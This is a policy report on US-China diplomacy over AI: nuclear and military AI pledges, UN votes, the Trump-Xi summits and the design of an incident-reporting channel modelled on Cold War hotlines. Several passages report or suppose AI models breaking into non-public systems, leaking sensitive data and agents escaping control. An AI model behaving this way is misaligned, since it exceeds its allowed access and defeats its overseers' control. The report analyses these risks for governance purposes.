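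China's readout of the September summit in Washington said more generally that AI should be "always under human control", a phrase Stan (2026) used as the headline of *‘Always under human control’*. Xi used much the same language in Shenzhen. He was talking about AI as a whole and did not mention military decisions. The closest thing to a Chinese text on military AI from a meeting of the two presidents is still the spokesperson's account of Lima, which refers to a "prudent and responsible attitude" but does not require a human to do anything.

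There are two plausible explanations. Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, and Bessent, who counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, may have described it as a military commitment. Or the presidents may have discussed war, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a promise that its armed forces had not thought through. The public evidence does not settle which is right, so for now it is safest to treat the understanding as one American official's description of a conversation.

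### How each country has acted in wider forums

Since 2023, both governments have had several chances to join other countries in supporting texts on military AI. Their choices help show how seriously they take such texts.

The United States wrote one of these texts, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November, dropping the sentence on nuclear weapons. Governments that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems properly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed the nonbinding declaration, but China has not.

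The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Both the United States and China endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that about a third of the countries present endorsed that text on the day. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 supporters, while RSIS (2026) counted more than 60 for the Seoul document.

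Both powers also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than they had to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese representative still promised to strengthen communication and contribute to global governance of military AI. It also quotes a Beijing newspaper that blamed the American absence on an unwillingness to accept "binding international rules", although the declaration was non-binding and China had not signed it either.

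At the United Nations, the American position has moved much further than the Chinese one. In 2023 the General Assembly considered its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In the committee vote, which the United Nations recorded as 164 to 5, the United States voted in favor and China abstained. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). In 2024 the United States also supported the first resolution on military AI in general, which only North Korea and Russia opposed in committee, according to the United Nations.

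On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on both subjects again, and the United States voted against both. It also opposed a new Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed that resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

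| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed it | Has not endorsed it |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
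| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained |

The US position changed after a new president took office. According to Klare, the US delegation explained its vote on military AI by saying that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An administration with this view can still reach a bilateral understanding with China, because no UN body will follow it up.

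Washington's vote against the resolution on nuclear command does not show that it wants AI to launch missiles. Britain and France also voted against the resolution, though both had already promised more than China did in Lima. The Assembly had "demanded" human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, from sensing to transmission, and nuclear powers rarely let other countries tell them how to run their arsenals, whether or not they agree with the demands.

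China has consistently supported general statements and avoided specific ones, committing to less than its speeches suggest. Chinese diplomats say they favour a ban on autonomous weapons, but their 2018 position paper proposed banning only a narrow class of them that few militaries would want. One condition for inclusion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started.

Governments met in Geneva the same week as the Shenzhen meeting to review the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged more than 120 governments to move towards negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. They agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press,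 2026). The diplomats in Geneva had spent years on the kind of definitions that Bessent's account lacks. The UN had held its first meeting on military AI in general only that June, a three-day "informal exchange" also in Geneva (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

### Are the promises worth anything?

Critics say that pledges of this kind only rule out things countries never meant to do, and that nobody can check whether they are kept. Sullivan largely conceded the first point when he said that no one was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. A leader like Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, has good reason to keep that control for himself.

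The second complaint is harder to answer, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command post. A briefing room looks the same from outside whether officers or an AI model wrote the options, and neither country would let the other's inspectors in. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) makes a related criticism, that rivalry between the powers and uneven commitments limit the effect of the UN resolution on nuclear command.

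*China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) called the Lima statement "a big victory" for Biden. Defenders of the statement can point out that China resisted it during more than a year of negotiations, which suggests that Beijing saw a drawback to agreeing. One reason may be that China, with a much smaller arsenal, has long avoided nuclear negotiations with Washington, and even one shared sentence weakens that position. However, China's reluctance is evidence only that making the promise had a drawback for Beijing, not that keeping it would.

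A better defence of the statement is that it could influence later decisions. As faster missiles leave less time to respond, officers in both countries will come under pressure to let machines do more. A Chinese or American general who proposes automatic launch now has to explain why the president should go back on a public statement. The statement also gives diplomats a reason to ask how the other side keeps humans in control, a question that would have sounded like spying before. RSIS similarly values the UN resolution as a platform for further talks, even though the nuclear powers did not vote for it.

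That defence works better for Lima, where both sides published the same words, than for Shenzhen, where Chinese officers have no text to cite. It also works only if somebody asks the questions. Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that the next administration would continue the agreement, and in the two years since, neither government has publicly explained what it means by human control. They could start by saying whether "the decision" to use nuclear weapons includes the warning that a leader acts on.

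## What have the Trump-Xi meetings produced on AI?

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, in Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Both governments have put two AI results in writing: a dialogue between officials and a plan for an incident channel. Trump and Bessent have described further understandings, but only in interviews and other remarks.

### Busan and a year without AI talks

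The two governments do not seem to have held any official dialogue on AI in 2025. Their officials met often that year, but mainly to contain a tariff war. Bessent and He Lifeng began economic and trade consultations in May 2025, and China's Commerce Ministry counts the New York talks of September 2026 as the eighth round. The ministry described that round as the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

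Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House fact sheet covers tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans. China's readout mentions AI once, listing it with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases as areas where Xi saw good prospects for cooperation. Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced ones. Neither government recorded any discussion of the dangers of AI.

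### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had given both governments a new reason to worry by the time Trump flew to Beijing the following May. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, where officials would deal with tariffs and business disputes, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

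Trump and Xi also gave the relationship a new label, "constructive strategic stability". Xi later said he wanted this to mean mainly cooperation, with competition kept within limits and differences under control, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), China's readout of the September talks. The AI dialogue is therefore part of a broader effort to steady relations, which makes it more secure when relations are good than when they are bad.

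Analysts, trade groups and former American officials saw "impressive optics" in Beijing but disappointing results, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Trump aftermath, space tactics, AI policy change* (2026). On AI they had a point, since the leaders had agreed only to talk. Officials held the first session four months later, which was slow for a subject both governments had called urgent, but faster than the six months between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks.

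### New York, 20 September

Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in New York three days before Xi arrived for his state visit. Trade took up most of the agenda. Xinhua's report, which China Daily ran under the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI only in its final sentence, which says the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that he also said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to try to agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control. People in the room in Geneva said Chinese officials had dismissed that worry as academic. If Bessent described the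 plan correctly, Chinese officials had now agreed to discuss it.

The New York session itself probably did not get far. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators said that time had been very tight, so the two countries would take up specific issues in November. The remark comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, and Beijing often uses it to signal its thinking on talks with Washington. It listed three likely topics:

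1. **Grading risks.** The two sides would work out what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.
3. **Widening the discussion.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a voice.

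The first topic is the most basic because, as Yuyuan Tantian argues, two governments cannot coordinate a response to a major risk if they define "major risk" differently. It will be hard to win support in Washington for the third topic because Kratsios objects to global governance.

Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong called the New York talks the first AI dialogue within the economic and trade consultations, which did not exist at the time of the Geneva talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) omitted this qualification and reported that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

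Calling the New York talks the first round may also have suited both governments. Trump's officials did not want to present themselves as continuing Biden's policy, and the Commerce Ministry could claim the new dialogue as its own. This is a guess about motives, and He Yadong may simply have been describing his own ministry's work. He reported "multiple points of consensus" on trade, but mentioned the AI dialogue separately and did not claim that it had produced any agreement.

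### The two texts of September

The agreement came at the end of the state visit. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its list of results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passage from each.

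| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of the dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
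| Incidents | An agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two governments announced only an agreement to create a channel, not a working one. The dialogue was further along, since both governments referred to its "next" exchange and so evidently counted the one in New York as part of it. The White House, however, dated the creation of the dialogue to the state visit.

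A meeting of officials in October would have satisfied the American wording ("by") but not the Chinese ("in"). A bigger problem is that neither government explained what an "exchange" was. Berkowitz assumed it would be a meeting of the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) referred to a "next round", which also suggests a session between officials. But The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording as a reference to the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, in which case the two presidents could fulfil the promise by briefly discussing AI.

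The commitments are also weak. The officials have to "exchange views" but don't have to reach a conclusion, and neither passage mentions safety, testing, misuse or human control. Xi had raised the last two in his talks with Trump on 24 September. According to China's readout, he proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse and malicious use of AI, and said that humans must keep control of it.

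Both texts include the word "benefits," so Chinese officials can now argue that the dialogue covers Beijing's main complaint, its limited access to chips. Xi seemed to be referring to export controls when he told Trump that the two AI powers should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

The White House's claim about the name also looks exaggerated. In a post after the summit, Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Xi might have given that impression out of politeness, without agreeing to rename anything.

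### What the leaders said in public

Trump sounded far less interested in cooperation than his Treasury secretary. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

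A few hours after Trump's post, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Bessent had already proposed the alert system. Roytburg sees an early sign that the administration's public stance does not fully match its private diplomacy.

Trump objects to limits on American companies and to any international authority over them, but an incident channel creates neither. A government can call its counterpart after an accident without having told a company how to build its models. Kratsios left room for such a channel in the same post in which he warned against global governance, writing that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence", as Stan reports.

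Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to slow AI development, although people in the American industry had been calling for it. The day before the White House talks, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while Chinese state media had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help America win it.

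But Xi wanted more than the status quo. He asked for joint work against misuse. According to China's readout, Trump agreed that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and cooperate more. That is hard to reconcile with wanting to leave AI exactly where it is. Trump may have been more accommodating in the meeting than online, or Chinese officials may have selected his most agreeable remarks.

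Beijing's tone remained friendly after the summit. On 28 September it called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

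The plan on testing was new. At Bletchley the Americans had discussed tests without China present, and now a senior cabinet member was proposing that the two countries learn from each other's methods. Such an exchange could be as modest as an American evaluator explaining how to check whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, without sharing the questions, the answers or the model.

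Bessent said he "expected" this exchange, not that China had agreed to it, and the September texts do not mention testing. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump was another obstacle. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sharing test methods would not oblige American companies to do anything, so Bessent could offer it without contradicting the president.

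### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Relations over technology were less warm, and a new American rule on Chinese access to chips took effect that same day.

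Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for guardrails, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he called them "minimum" guardrails, while Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) uses the word "joint". News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI* (2026) reports a vaguer statement that the two men wanted to work together on safety rules. Trump also said they talked about super intelligence with great interest but did not define it.

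At the leaders' summit the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hold back innovation. He evidently distinguishes between rules that the United States and China might choose for themselves and rules that other countries help to write, but he has not yet said what rules the two countries might choose.

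China's official readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has one sentence from Xi about AI, after his remarks on Taiwan, trade, drugs and fraud. It does not mention guardrails, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The following table separates these written points from American officials' spoken claims.

| Point about Shenzhen | Who made it | In China's readout? |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries need guardrails for AI | Trump, in remarks after the meeting | No |
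| Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television the next day | No |
| The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi | Yes |
| The two countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Trump, according to China | Yes |
| The governments will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship | Both leaders, according to China | Yes, with no mention of AI |

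In its September readout, Xinhua described Trump as talking about "artificial intelligence" (人工智能). In November, it reported that he had asked for cooperation on "super intelligence" (超级智能), his favourite term for AI, but it kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi. Chinese officials are now willing to repeat Trump's term when they attribute it to him, but they have not adopted it themselves.

The action plan could matter more for AI than anything Trump and Xi said about it. If officials write the AI dialogue into the plan, with dates and responsible ministries, either side would find it harder to let the dialogue lapse, as both did after Geneva. But the leaders did not say what the plan would contain, and it could just as easily cover only other issues, such as soybeans and deportation flights.

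### Did the November exchange take place?

As of 5 December, there appears to be no public record of a separate AI session in November. Two days before Trump and Xi met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries had set the next dialogue for November, but he did not say that it had taken place (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

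Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, and Xinhua lists He Lifeng among those who sat with Xi in the meeting with Trump, so Bessent and He could have discussed AI on the sidelines without announcing it. The governments may instead consider the presidents' own conversation to have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had anticipated.

Still, the silence is some evidence that no separate session took place. China had reported the AI talks in New York within a day. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade had first met on 13 November, in a video call about tariffs, and that a working group on agriculture would follow soon. The board and the AI dialogue had appeared in the same September lists of results. Beijing also had good reason to publicise any AI talks, because it wants to look responsible on AI.

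Bessent also did not report any AI session when he returned. He told CNBC about the understanding on military decisions and said it had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne. The dialogue could also take up this kind of problem.

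Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They will be short of time there as well, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### How analysts read the results

Few outsiders think the meetings achieved much on AI, and opinions differ on whether a modest arrangement was the right goal. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthroughs after the Washington summit but valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. On this view, giving officials counterparts they know and can call matters more than the details of the arrangement.

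George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. He said AI and chips were much more contentious. If he is right, the drawback of having trade negotiators handle AI is that Bessent and He Lifeng will be tempted to use their meetings for easier trade issues instead. The Board of Trade's progress since September suggests that this may already be happening.

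Yuyuan Tantian was the most hopeful. After interviewing a former OpenAI engineer, participants in track 2 talks and others, it concluded that cooperation was more likely than a few months earlier and that both governments were willing. As a state media account, it had an interest in sounding positive, and it was writing before the November deadline. One interviewee, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, expected the federal government to move slowly and suggested that his state could go first. Although California can regulate companies within its borders, it has no authority to represent the US government in a crisis.

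ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting launched the AI dialogue but left the competition over technology unresolved. That competition made the Geneva talks difficult, and the new dialogue has no mandate to settle it. By October, experts at the Brookings Institution were discussing practical ways to run the talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

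Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that an alert system starts to work only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss next what a developer must do before it releases a powerful model, though he thinks an idea that has become US policy stands in the way. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is related, but the two governments could share notes on good tests without taking the harder step of requiring companies to pass them.

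## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a line for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not explained how it would work. Rival powers have run crisis lines for more than sixty years, and that history suggests where this one could go wrong. An AI line would also face a new difficulty, because the first people to know about an incident will usually work for a company, which may have good reasons not to report it.

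### What the governments have settled

Bessent has described the channel's scope in different ways. The proposal he took to New York covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two governments then referred only to "incidents". In his November speech, he described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If a criminal gang used an American model to shut down a hospital in Shanghai, that would be a serious incident involving an American model, but it might not threaten anyone's national security, so Washington's duty to report it would depend on the wording.

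The two governments may have announced the channel before they had a plan for it. A week after the announcement, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Bessent may have given the interview before the announcement, or he may have meant the detailed procedure. On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement on how the channel would be staffed, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. Neither government seems to have published these details since.

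| Question | Public position | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Incidents" in both September texts; "serious" ones in Bessent's speech | A definition and a threshold |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | Trade officials, diplomats, technical agencies or soldiers |
| What must the sender disclose? | Nothing | Whether to name the model, the company and the cause |
| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent | A deadline |
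| What does the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it has to reply, help or hold back |

Xinhua's report on the November speech mentions the AI dialogue but not the channel (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). This omission is weak evidence that Beijing has become less interested in the idea, since a short news story leaves out a lot and China's cabinet had included the channel in its own list of results.

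The trade negotiators who run the AI talks can agree to create an emergency line, but the line needs staff on duty at all hours who can tell a malfunctioning model from a cyberattack. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggests one possible arrangement. On the American side, the State Department would lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading developers. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of models before release.

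Karson and Koh want civilians to run the channel because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt contacts between the two militaries. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan, has proposed a military hotline instead (Baptista and Chen, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The countries may end up with both, since their militaries have agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid cannot tell in the first hour whether a company lost control of it or an army sent it, so the civilian and military desks in each capital would need a quick way to check with each other.

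### From the company to the other capital

A company has to notice an incident before anyone can send a warning about it. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that frontier models caused a series of cybersecurity breaches from July 2026 and that some came to light only months later. The public learned of some breaches because the companies themselves reported them.

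The company then has to tell its government. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the US standards agency, describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body. The US government has mostly relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to Brown, Bessent told *The Axios Show* that even the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to step in if a company goes ahead despite safety concerns.

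Company policies do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, although the company said it would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Because that promise concerns dangerous abilities, it might not cover a break-in by a less capable model. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no direct channel to the Chinese government.

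China is probably ahead in incident reporting. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Karson and Koh add that the country's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, though they consider reporting systems underdeveloped in both China and the US.

Officials next have to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Karson and Koh would count a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and clearly hostile acts by a state, which they would handle elsewhere. This would keep minor incidents out of the channel, but it would also exclude most AI incidents so far. In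 June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Beijing may not need to hear about that, but it would surely want to know if the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, even if nobody was hurt.

Under Bessent's wording, each country would report on its own models, which raises another problem. In his interview with *The Axios Show*, he mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Beijing would have been responsible for reporting that incident, but an American company had the data.

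Once officials decide to send a warning, they have to choose between speed and accuracy. It can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. But Jiang worries about cyber exchanges that escalate too fast for people to intervene. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. So the first message would have to be short and incomplete. It might say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, and the details could follow.

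The receiver also has to know that the message is real. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so a coded text over a dedicated link is safer than a telephone call. The link should not depend on the ordinary internet, which the incident itself might disrupt.

Getting an answer may be the hardest part. Baptista and Chen quote Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that Chinese officials avoid talking to Washington until their leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A warning would probably stall between the company and the government in the United States, and between the duty officer and the leadership in China. The governments could reduce the Chinese delay by authorising duty officers in advance to confirm receipt and say whether they can see any effects, without taking a position on who is to blame.

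### Reasons to stay silent

Even a well-designed line depends on people who want to use it, and they may hesitate because an honest warning could reveal what a model can do. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, Chinese intelligence would learn that the model could find such flaws and perhaps where to look for this one. A warning can also expose a weakness. A government that reported a fault in the AI software running its power stations would tell its rival when the grid was easiest to attack.

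Companies also have legal worries. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A company lawyer who expects that kind of suit will want to control what the company discloses, and is unlikely to welcome a rule that sends two governments an early account of an incident the company only half understands. Al-Sayed has the opposite concern, that a channel between states would draw attention away from the developers responsible for the failure. Governments could address both concerns by promising not to use the first notice in court while still holding the company liable for the incident itself.

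The receiver may not believe the warning. A state that had launched a deliberate attack would also want to call it an accident, so the claim proves little by itself. The sender could make it more credible by doing something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting the system down at a stated time or handing over the network addresses its agents were using. The receiver could check both within minutes.

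Karson and Koh think the channel should be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. They argue that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier arrangements, but will have less reason to do so if both governments feel equally exposed to the risk. A voluntary channel is surely easier to agree on, but if Beijing sees strange activity and has heard nothing from Washington, it cannot tell whether there was no American accident or Washington chose not to report one. A duty to notify would make silence more informative, though only if each side believed that the other usually complied.

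### What earlier hotlines teach

Washington and Moscow created their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomats communicated. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) recalls that the Soviet embassy gave its urgent messages to a telegraph runner and prayed that he would not stop to chat on the way. The hotline was a teleprinter, not the red telephone many people imagine. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other could translate the message and think before replying. According to War on the Rocks, they used the hotline dozens of times.

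A channel for reporting AI incidents would have to let one government explain an alarming event before the other could misread it, much as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did in June 1967. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked the Soviets to inform the right people. Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

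In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI agreement could usefully copy the word "unexplained", which lets a government send a warning before it knows the cause. The risk-of-war threshold is also useful because it depends partly on how the other side might react. It would therefore cover an AI agent that entered a missile command's computers but did no damage. Ruhl suggests that an AI version could also require advance notice of major training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems, which would be far more intrusive than anything the US and Chinese governments have discussed in public.

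In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed to stay out of each other's way, refrain from mock attacks on each other's ships and meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Because naval officers did most of the work out of public view, the meetings continued even when relations between the two countries were bad. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose something similar for AI, with shared definitions, regular exchanges, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. Their model is the US-China talks on military safety at sea. Those talks are a mixed precedent, because China cancelled a round of them in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

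The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, are the closest match for a notification channel. Their staff work around the clock and exchange messages in a set format, mostly about arms control agreements. Routine traffic keeps the equipment working, and staff on each side learn from it what a normal message looks like. Karson and Koh therefore want regular non-emergency exchanges on the AI line too. Al-Sayed points out that the comparison is limited because the nuclear centres passed on information about the governments' own actions, whereas a government may know little about an incident inside a private laboratory.

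A warning can also fail because it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew. An alert about an American AI agent would be just as useless if it stayed at China's Foreign Ministry while the people defending the power grid mistook the agent's activity for an attack.

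The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Calls on the defence hotline need 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh, so it would be too slow for a fast-moving incident. It has worked at least once. Ruhl cites reports that in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack, General Mark Milley used it to tell his counterpart "I'm going to call you ahead of time" if the United States were going to attack.

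The failed calls are better known. Calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Chinese officials also refused an American call in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon over the American coast. China's defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China has therefore not taken American calls either when it was the injured party or when its own balloon caused the incident.

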